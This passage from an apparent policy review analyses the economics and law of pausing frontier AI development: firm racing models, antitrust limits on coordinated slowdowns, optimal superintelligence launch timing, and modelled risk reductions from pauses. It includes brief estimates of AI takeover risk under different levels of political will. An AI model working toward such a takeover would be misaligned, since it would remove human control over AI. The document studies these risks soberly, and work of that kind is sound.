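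In Tan's model, the size of a disaster doesn't affect a state's decision to race, because the risk is the same whether the state leads or follows. A firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* faces nearly the same situation when it is tied with its rival and expects the rival to race regardless. Slowing down then doesn't change the risk, which depends only on the leading firm's capability.

A firm with a lead lowers the hazard directly by holding back, at least until its rival catches up. A rival that sees the slowdown may also slow down in response, which makes the reduction in hazard last.

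### How far the assumptions matter

Fudenberg and Koh prove these results for two firms, but note in *Racing to Ruin* that one of them extends to any number. If every firm sees every stop immediately, no firm goes past the point where the last remaining firm would stop. Knowing that the last firm would stop there, the second-to-last can safely stop too, and so on back to the first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, find that danger tends to rise with the number of firms, but the firms in their model don't watch and respond to one another in this way. In practice, more companies probably make pacing harder, since each one has to be monitored and might not be rational.

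The model assumes that safety progress comes from outside the firms and continues at the same speed whatever they do. But if safety researchers need new frontier models to study, pacing could slow their work. With a constant hazard of 3 percent a year, the firms prefer pacing if safety advances at 0.9, but they prefer racing if pacing would cut that speed to 0.5. A firm could also put more effort into safety, which would raise g and reduce what both firms lose by pacing.

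The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily. Firms that ignore that harm are the more serious problem for everyone else. With g at 0.5, two profit-maximising firms would race at a hazard of 3 percent a year, which adds up to a 26 percent chance of disaster over a decade. Both would be satisfied with that choice, so better monitoring and more trust wouldn't change it.

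### Would a slowdown protect the leaders' profits?

Some critics think that the companies' interest in slowing down has little to do with danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz for the warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Doctorow thinks the fear itself is mistaken, as the headline of Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) indicates. Horowitz worries that a handful of frontier labs could dominate AI if governments restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, *Ben Horowitz*, 2026). Karpf adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing.

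Amodei has answered that pacing would hold back the best models without restricting companies that are catching up. In a post on X archived by The Code, he argues that this hurts the frontier labs' business interests. He also mentions that California's safety law SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million.

The model gives this reply some support. Its pacing strategy lets the follower race until it erases the leader's lead. But the follower can never overtake the leader, which is considerable reassurance for the leading company.

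The model can't settle the dispute, because its assumptions remove the usual reason for a cartel. Development costs nothing in the model, so the firms save no money by slowing down. Since a is larger than b, joint progress always raises both firms' profits. If b were larger than a, the lower cutoff would be negative, and both firms would choose to slow down even if there were no danger. Savings on research would have a similar effect. A company's willingness to join a slowdown is therefore poor evidence that the danger is real, and the critics are right to want someone other than the companies to set the pace.

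### The competition-law problem

The kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe needs no agreement, since each firm responds to what it sees. This matters legally because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

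Felstead finds that the risk varies across GovAI's versions of a pause. Voluntary pausing under public pressure carries little risk, a shared auditor that contracts separately with each lab carries more, and a formal agreement carries a great deal. Notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make the agreement easier to prove.

Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help companies in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. Even so, the threat of years of litigation and triple damages could deter companies from agreeing to pause.

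On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A public offer to slow down if others do would help rivals reach the pacing equilibrium, so the suit could discourage the signals on which tacit restraint depends.

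Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and antitrust exemptions. A later Law360 report, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes the request as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

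Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome official guidance on what is allowed. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Europe has no equivalent waiver to request because, as Constantin notes, the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

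Legislation would avoid most of this. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy, though he sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon. The limits on the pace of development that Amodei proposed in November would work the same way. A statute could also bind firms that face a 3 percent annual hazard and would rather race.

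## How long is it worth waiting?

Even a single decision-maker with no rivals would have to choose when to end a pause. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the risk from advanced AI. But it also delays any benefits of the technology, and in the meantime people keep dying of other causes and humanity stays exposed to other dangers.

### A rule for when to launch

Suppose somebody has to decide when to launch a superintelligence, and the launch either succeeds or ends in catastrophe. The launch risk, P, is the chance of catastrophe at that moment. It starts at p₀ and falls at a rate of k a year as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀e^(−kt). Until the launch there is also a background hazard of m a year from everything else, which a successful launch would remove. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

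e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)).

Waiting one more year lowers the launch risk, P, by about kP. It also adds a risk of about m(1 − P), the chance of dying during the wait and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction is larger than the added risk. The chance of survival is greatest if the launch happens when the two are equal, at a launch risk of m/(m + k). If the risk is already below that level, it is best to launch at once.

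Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls at 10 percent a year. If only the survival of people alive today matters, m is their ordinary mortality rate, about 2.5 percent a year for a population with an average of 40 years left. The rule is then to launch when the risk reaches 20 percent, after about 9 years. A person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch.

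If the goal is humanity's survival, m covers only dangers that could end humanity, such as an engineered pandemic. If m is 0.1 percent a year, the rule is to launch once the risk of launching falls to about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years. Humanity's chance of survival is then 95 percent. By the launch, 62 percent of the people alive at the start would have died of ordinary causes.

The risk threshold for launching doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a single safety breakthrough that cut the risk from 50 to 30 percent would bring either launch forward by about five years without making it safer. A lasting increase in the speed of safety research would lower the threshold. If k doubled to 20 percent, living people should launch at a risk of 11 percent instead of 20, and after 7.5 years instead of 9.

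The rule ignores the value of the years spent waiting, which matters if life after a launch would be only a little longer or better than life now. It also assumes that k is known and constant. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a minimal model of this kind to Binder, who published it in 2021.

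### Whose survival counts

Most of the gap between 9 and 39 years comes from an ethical disagreement. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) works out what follows if all possible future people count. If humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives, even on a conservative estimate. But the chance of getting there at all matters far more than the date, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

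On this view, the only good reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first. One estimate puts the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, below 1 in 870,000 a year. If that were the only background danger, the rule would imply a wait of at least 107 years in the same example. This is far shorter than 10 million years because the launch risk halves every seven years, so waiting longer than about a century would gain almost nothing. It is uncertain whether safety research could keep up that pace for a century.

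*Astronomical Waste* also considers people who hold a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of those who exist or will exist anyway. They have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The rule with m at 2.5 percent is the simplest version of that comparison.

Many people probably care about both living people and later generations. Suppose living people would accept a tenth less chance of reaching a good outcome for the sake of later generations. In the example, they could then wait about 19 years instead of 9, and the launch risk would fall from 20 to 7 percent. Even a modest concern for the future therefore makes a large difference, because waiting somewhat past the best date for living people lowers their chance of a good outcome only slightly.

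### How much risk is growth worth?

The stopping rule doesn't take into account how good a successful launch would be. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the first of two models, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent annual chance of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a person's annual consumption. The risk from an additional year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, while the growth adds 10 percent. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop using AI when it is worth ten times annual consumption.

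How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Society should then use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as it does with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years. People would be 57 percent richer, and the total risk would be 4 percent. If the annual risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the risk from each year of AI would be as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gained, so society shouldn't use it at all.

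In the second model, society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. These are the highest risks it should accept:

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk. Longer lives are worth much more risk. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 percent, which is about equal to the cutoff for growth alone when the coefficient is 2, but far below the cutoff when AI also extends lives. Unless the value of extra consumption falls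 very slowly, the case for accepting a substantial risk depends mainly on medicine.

Jones also tried giving the future more weight. With unlimited consumption and a coefficient of 2, the cutoff fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI didn't extend lives, but rose from 30 to 91 percent if it did, because future generations would live longer too. The second result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because society in this model can only adopt AI now or never. Future generations could enjoy the same long lives if a safer AI arrived decades later, so giving them more weight should favour waiting if waiting is possible.

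Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was optimal in some cases.

### Is standing still safe?

Waiting can itself be dangerous. In 2020, four years before he made the case for racing to superintelligence, Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it has technology that could destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his view, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chance of long-term survival.

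*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a simpler argument. Suppose that at the present stage of technology there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is 9.5 percent if humanity takes ten years to pass through this stage, and 4.9 percent if it takes five. Going faster therefore means less time in danger, provided that later stages become safe enough. If they never do, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed.

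If development stopped permanently at any stage with a constant risk of catastrophe, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a setback that returns the world to 1924. Each year might be less dangerous than a year is today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

The argument requires a reason to expect the danger to fall eventually. One is that richer societies value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. Risk would then rise and later fall as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the danger in the 2020 model comes from consumption, while the worst real dangers probably come from technology.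 Trammell and Aschenbrenner now use a model in which technology itself raises the danger, which they think answers this criticism. In that model, long-term survival is still possible if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the same assumption that made Jones's society cautious.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the original result applies to an economy where humans are still in charge, and that a lack of coordination could prevent the spending on safety. An AI race threatens both human control and coordination.

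Even if the theory is right, it gives little reason to oppose a pause in frontier AI. It concerns speeding up all technologies equally, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that it may be much better to speed up some and slow down others. Vaccine research could continue while AI developers paused. Their simplest result also applies only to state hazard. With step hazard, if each step carries a fixed risk, taking the steps faster doesn't lower the total risk, but stopping avoids the risk from later steps. Sensible safety policy would make speeding up helpful in more cases, but not all.

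In a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever. For a temporary pause in one technology, it mainly shows that m is not zero.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison people often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and asks which launch date would give people alive today the most years of life.

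The paper first compares launching now with never launching. People have 40 years left on average. If a successful launch permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, where P is the probability that the launch kills everyone, so P can be as high as about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

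Hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never, so the paper then allows waiting. Unlike the simple stopping rule, its formula counts the years lived before the launch. With a gain of 1,400 years this adds only three or four months to the 9-year wait, but with a gain of 20 years it would more than double the wait. For the 1,400-year case, the formula gives these delays:

| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
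|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 36 years | 22 years | 16 years | 10 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

Launching early makes more sense when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the starting risk is 50 percent and progress is 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers the launch risk by half a percentage point but adds more than a point in ordinary deaths. If the risk falls 90 percent a year, waiting is well worthwhile at first, but after 20 months the risk is about 1 percent and further waiting can do little to reduce it. The longest waits are justified when the rate of progress is between these extremes.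 When the starting risk is very high, however, even slow progress justifies a long wait, because an early launch would almost certainly fail.

Pessimism about safety research therefore doesn't always support a long pause. For people alive today, slow progress can be a reason not to pause at all if the risk is moderate, but from humanity's point of view it is a reason to wait longer. With m at 0.1 percent, a 50 percent risk that fell by only 1 percent a year would justify waiting about 170 years.

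### What the 97 percent depends on

The 97 percent figure has attracted the most attention, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table shows this for a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, no discounting | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
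| The same, with the future discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Discounted at 3%, with life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 60 years of life, no discounting | 33% | 19.5 years | 6% |

Discounting has such a large effect because most of the benefit lies centuries away. A person who discounts at 3 percent a year values 1,400 years of life less than twice as much as 40 years. In this example, discounting changes the delay less than it changes the now-or-never limit, but that isn't true in every case. With progress of only 1 percent a year, the same discount rate changes the result from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

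By contrast, a better quality of life after launch shortens the best delay. But even if life afterwards were infinitely better, the best delay in the third row would still be 3.6 years. Only the chance of reaching that life would then matter, as in the simple stopping rule.

Bostrom also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as people accumulate them. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Diminishing value makes the decision-maker more cautious, but setting its strength to a typical figure from health economics doesn't change the overall conclusions.

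In another version, nobody knows the launch risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. The best plan then has no fixed launch date. Developers launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails. This is closer to GovAI's proposal for pauses that depend on test results than to the fixed six-month pause in the 2023 open letter. Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is about when in development to pause, which depends on when safety research is most productive.

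### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom had left future generations out of his analysis, since Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade people to care about the far future. Bostrom's paper states this limit openly and leaves the wider analysis for later. Häggström calls that passage a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers may still act on.

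Bostrom has replied to critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth studying by itself. He adds that governments give much less attention to people who may live thousands of years from now than to their present citizens. The paper says that its analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy.

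The omission matters most when the risk is high. In the now-or-never model, a 97 percent chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of 97 percent of people, even though the first might leave nobody alive to rebuild. Jones makes the same simplification and notes that many people would see extinction as worse, which would justify lower cutoffs. Bostrom answers that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. That is a fair reading of the model, but it also means that the figure does not establish a tolerable level of risk.

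Häggström also objects that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately despite a 95 percent risk. Under the undiscounted formula, this happens only if a year of work would lower the risk by less than about 0.06 percent of its current level, and almost nobody who proposes a pause expects so small a reduction.

Unlike a patient offered surgery, people can't opt out of the risk from a launch. Häggström thinks a launch should require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of death by AI in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, which a poll could test. Consent is a problem for a pause as well, since some of the people who die during it might have preferred to take the risk. But it seems reasonable to require more agreement for a launch than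 for a pause, because a majority can end a pause, while extinction can't be reversed.

The best time to launch also depends on how long a person has left to live. In the example with a 50 percent risk falling at 10 percent a year, under the stopping rule someone with 10 years left should prefer to launch now, and someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about 12 years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. He thinks concern for relatives doesn't clearly change this, because people care about their parents as well as their children, but this argument leaves out concern for people not yet born.

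The argument about the worst off also assumes that they would get the treatments. If only one person in ten did and the rest gained nothing, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. That average would justify a risk of up to 77 percent, but nine people in ten would be taking the risk for no benefit. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others but treats the question as outside the paper's scope, though anyone negotiating a pause between countries would find it hard to set aside.

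Finally, people might live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine or narrower AI cut the death rate by 90 percent, then without discounting, the best delay in the example would rise from 9 to 32 years. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, even before it arrived, if people could see it coming. The effect is smaller in his fuller models, where discounting and a better life after launch still favour going ahead. The paper doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is, which is a serious gap, because the case for haste depends on there being no other cure. Bostrom has replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far. He adds that AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

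Bostrom worries that a delay might never end. People tend to put off frightening things when the day comes, and the officials in charge of a launch would rarely be very old or very ill, so each new group might find its own reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent this unless one actor or an international body controls the timing, and a strong global agreement would create that control. A pause that expires unless renewed offers some protection, whereas somebody would have to take responsibility for lifting a ban that lasts until safety is shown.

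## How much safety does a pause buy?

Waiting makes sense only if the risk falls in the meantime. The timing models in the previous section assume a rate of decline, such as 10 percent a year. Changing that rate moves the best launch date by years. The real rate depends on what safety researchers can do with the time, who else stops, and when in development the pause begins.

### What the time is for

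The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, made the basic case for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He argues that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure the next systems they build won't destroy humanity, and that they fail if they run out of time at any stage. Someone who thinks the danger is fanciful can reject this argument. But in Carlsmith's view, an opponent of restraint who accepts the danger is planning to die in the scenarios where survival requires a slowdown.

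The necessary length of a pause depends on who does the safety research. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so if the problem is hard and only they work on it, the pause would have to be very long. Some pessimists would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects the biological versions of that plan to take more than a decade, because people would have to develop the enhancement, create the enhanced humans and wait for them to do the research at human speed. He puts more hope in automated safety research, in which AI systems do most of the work. These systems are fast and easy to copy, but they still need time, and a pause would have to leave them enough computing power.

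Carlsmith also has a test for when a pause should end. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 percent. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose survival counts. He thinks reductions of this size are easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

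Carlsmith's death rate is less than a third of the 2.5 percent that Bostrom uses. It is the better guide for a pause of a few years because it is the share of people who would die each year. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls at 10 percent a year, using Carlsmith's rate instead of Bostrom's lengthens the best wait for people alive now from 9 years to about 20. This somewhat overstates the change, since their death rate would rise as they aged.

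Most of Carlsmith's doubts are about how a pause would work in practice. Enforcing one between rival states might concentrate power, for example by merging all development into a single project or by relying on one country's military dominance. It might also let authoritarian states catch up. He therefore wants the world to build the ability to slow down and to use it when the evidence justifies doing so, with safety checks at each new level of capability and a way to approve the next step. He rejects demands for something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because waiting has risks too.

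### A rate that nobody has measured

Without measurements of safety progress, Gan's takeoff model bases its rate on a forecast. As in the race between three labs, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The forecast used for the rate is another one from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which looks for ways to slow American developers that would minimize existential risk. The paper puts the risk at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

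Gan treats that improvement as the effect of a 12-month pause and solves for the rate of safety progress that would produce it. The answer is that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so a year removes 64 percent. The model therefore can't show that a year's pause would work, because it starts from a judgment that one would. It can show how much depends on the rate. Putting other rates into Gan's equation, with the risk without a pause held at 75 percent, gives these results:

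| Later hazard removed by a month of research | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 4.2% (half as productive) | 57% |
| 8.3% (Gan's figure) | 40% |
| 15.8% (twice as productive) | 17% |

Gan's figure is about ten times as fast as the 10 percent a year in the earlier example. If the launch risk fell that fast from 50 percent, the best wait would be about 3 years for people alive today and 6 years for humanity's survival, instead of 9 and 39 years. Fast safety progress would therefore settle much of the argument about future generations, because the two waits would differ by only about three years.

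In this model, extra computing power helps less than extra time. Gan assumes that half of what labs learn about safety requires no dedicated computing power, and that the other half depends on computing power with diminishing returns. If a lab moves all its computing power for capability research to safety, it has 11 times as much for safety but learns only 2.2 times as fast. If it uses all its chips to serve customers instead, it learns at half the usual speed. An agreement that stops training without requiring safety work could therefore waste much of the pause.

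Safety researchers could keep studying existing models during a pause, and Carlsmith thinks research on real AI systems should be the pause's main purpose. A common objection is that safety researchers need frontier models to study, so pausing frontier development would stop their work too. Amodei makes a version of this objection when he compares the 2023 models to bacteria, and Bostrom adds that until the final system exists, nobody knows which algorithms and designs to make safe. The objection is stronger against a long pause, because researchers try the most promising ideas first and may run out of useful things to learn from the same models.

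### What a joint pause leaves in Gan's scenarios

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the takeoff model to two countries, one six months behind the other. The model gives the residual risks below if both countries pause at the start of the takeoff, continue their safety research and then resume. These figures all follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The figures for pauses in the low-risk case come from scaling down the hazards in the main scenario.

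| Scenario | Race | 12-month pause | 24-month pause | 36-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 80% | 27% | 7% | 2.3% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18 | 87% | Not given | 26% | 10% |
| Low risk (25% for one lab alone, not 75%) | 28% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Both countries' programmes run to completion | 99% | Not given | 79% | Not given |

In the main scenario, the first year of a pause removes 53 percentage points of risk, the second 20, and the third between 4 and 5. A fourth year would remove only 0.8 points. By Carlsmith's test, that fourth year would do living people about as much good as harm, but it would still be worthwhile for humanity's survival.

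The other scenarios assume that whichever country finishes its takeoff first ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. Without that assumption, the risk is 79 percent even after a 24-month pause, because the follower continues through the most dangerous part of its own takeoff with its safety knowledge growing at only half the leader's normal rate. This is still better than the 99 percent risk from a race under the same conditions, but what happens after the pause can matter more than whether it lasts one year or three.

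These figures also affect whether a pause would hold. If two equally dangerous sides together create an 80 percent risk, each alone creates a risk of about 55 percent. With Y = 1 and Z = 4 in the payoff table, a joint pause then holds without enforcement only if the residual risk is at most about 25 percent. The residual risk is slightly above that limit with a 12-month pause and well below it with a 24-month pause. A longer pause gives each side more to lose by breaking it, but also allows more time for a secret breach.

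### Chips and algorithms that pile up

If companies keep building data centres and improving algorithms during a pause, AI capabilities could jump when it ends. Bostrom includes this in a list of ways a pause could backfire. The world would also have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, and nobody could then control their spread.

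Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The formulas then imply that a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months would take roughly 11 months after a one-year pause, 6.5 months after two years and 3.6 months after three. The 2.3 percent risk in the main scenario therefore applies to a takeoff in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in less than four months.

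The model still gives a low risk because when steps follow each other more quickly, the total step hazard stays the same and the state hazard falls, as each dangerous system is the newest one for less time. Even if nobody learned anything from it, a one-year pause at the start would lower one lab's risk by 4.7 points, since the time saved at dangerous levels later would outweigh the time added at a fairly harmless one.

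Gan acknowledges that this could reverse if rushing makes each step more dangerous. That seems likely, because developers would have less time to test each new system before building the next. So the 2.3 percent figure is probably too low, even if the assumed rate of safety progress is right.

A controlled restart would answer much of the objection. After a one-year pause, a lab could follow its original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. If it also spent the whole pause on safety, the risk would be 2 percent in Gan's single-lab model, or 8 percent if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than assumed. However, customers would get no service for 30 months. Developers would also have to accept a limit on the pace of development just when they had the most unused capacity, so an agreement would need to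 cover the restart as well as the stop.

Governments could also limit the stockpile itself. Carlsmith notes that advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that produce them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Algorithms are harder to restrict. He cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

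*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of the gain in efficiency, about sixfold a year, which would cut the two years to about 15 months. A pause would probably slow these gains by leaving less computing power for experiments, though automated research could speed them up. Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power could stay effective for at least a few years if they tightened as algorithms improved. He is much less hopeful about keeping them effective for decades, partly because policing algorithmic research around the world would take a frightening amount of surveillance.

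### Who stops and who carries on

A pause may also restrain careful developers while careless ones carry on. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argued that a global pause was highly unlikely. Critics replied that a pause in some countries could be a stopgap until stronger international rules were ready. Belrose answered that a stopgap doesn't guarantee those rules will arrive, and that its supporters have to say whether, without them, a partial pause would be worse than no pause.

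Since then the heads of the leading American labs have endorsed pacing, which makes a slowdown across the American industry more plausible than it was in 2023. But Belrose's question is still fair, because no agreement binds both the United States and China to slow down. Carlsmith replies that political will could change drastically as the effects of AI become obvious, and that treating cooperation as hopeless can make it so.

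In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, almost as low as the 27 percent from a joint pause. The follower is 12 months behind, so the leader uses up its whole lead but still finishes first. A longer pause would let the follower overtake it. If both programmes run to completion, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

Some kinds of restraint can do harm when a rival doesn't share them. A monthly limit on the risk the leader takes reduces the danger from its own systems, but in Gan's scenario it raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader mostly late in the takeoff, so the less careful follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous. Belrose's worry is therefore justified for badly designed restraint, but it doesn't rule out a short pause by a country with a clear lead.

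Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025):

| Who is willing to act | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Rival states, which agree to slow down for perhaps ten years | 7% |
| The US government, which secures one to three years for safety work | 13% |
| The leading company, which spends a lead of some months on safety | 20% |
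| Only a small group inside the leading company | 45% |
| Almost nobody | 75% |

These are one researcher's judgments, and they combine the effects of time and effort. The risk falls by 25 points when the leading company as a whole takes the problem seriously, although that provides only months of extra time. Moving from there to a ten-year international slowdown lowers the risk by a further 13 points. If Greenblatt is right, how developers use the first months matters more than how many years they get.

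Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small example of one company acting alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime. At Gan's rate of safety progress, 2 to 3 extra days of research would remove less than 1 percent of later hazard, compared with 11 percent for a full six weeks. The estimate doesn't count any improvement that Anthropic makes to its own model in that time.

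### When does a pause buy the most?

Bostrom's case for going fast and then waiting depends on safety research speeding up once AGI exists. Before then, he expects moderate progress from work on weaker systems. Developers who have AGI can test it in confinement, study its inner workings and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at the earlier moderate pace, and very slow progress after that.

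In Bostrom's model, the best pause often lasts a few months or a few years and begins once AGI is ready but before developers deploy it widely. Under many parameter settings, it is even better to speed up development before that point, so that the burst of safety progress comes sooner. Bostrom also warns that if people see no benefit from an early pause, they may be less willing to pause later, when it would help.

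In Gan's model, pausing earlier is usually better, because the knowledge researchers gain during a pause protects only the systems built after it. Gan tests two reasons to wait: safety research might become more productive as AI improves, and early findings might become obsolete. The table gives the results for one lab that pauses for 12 months, with a starting risk of 75 percent.

| Assumption about safety research | Best time to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
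|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout, all findings last | At once | 60 points | 60 points |
| Three times as productive by the end | At once | 60 points | 60 points |
| Half of early knowledge becomes obsolete | Month 2 | 44 points | 44 points |
| Both changes | Month 9 | 45 points | 48 points |

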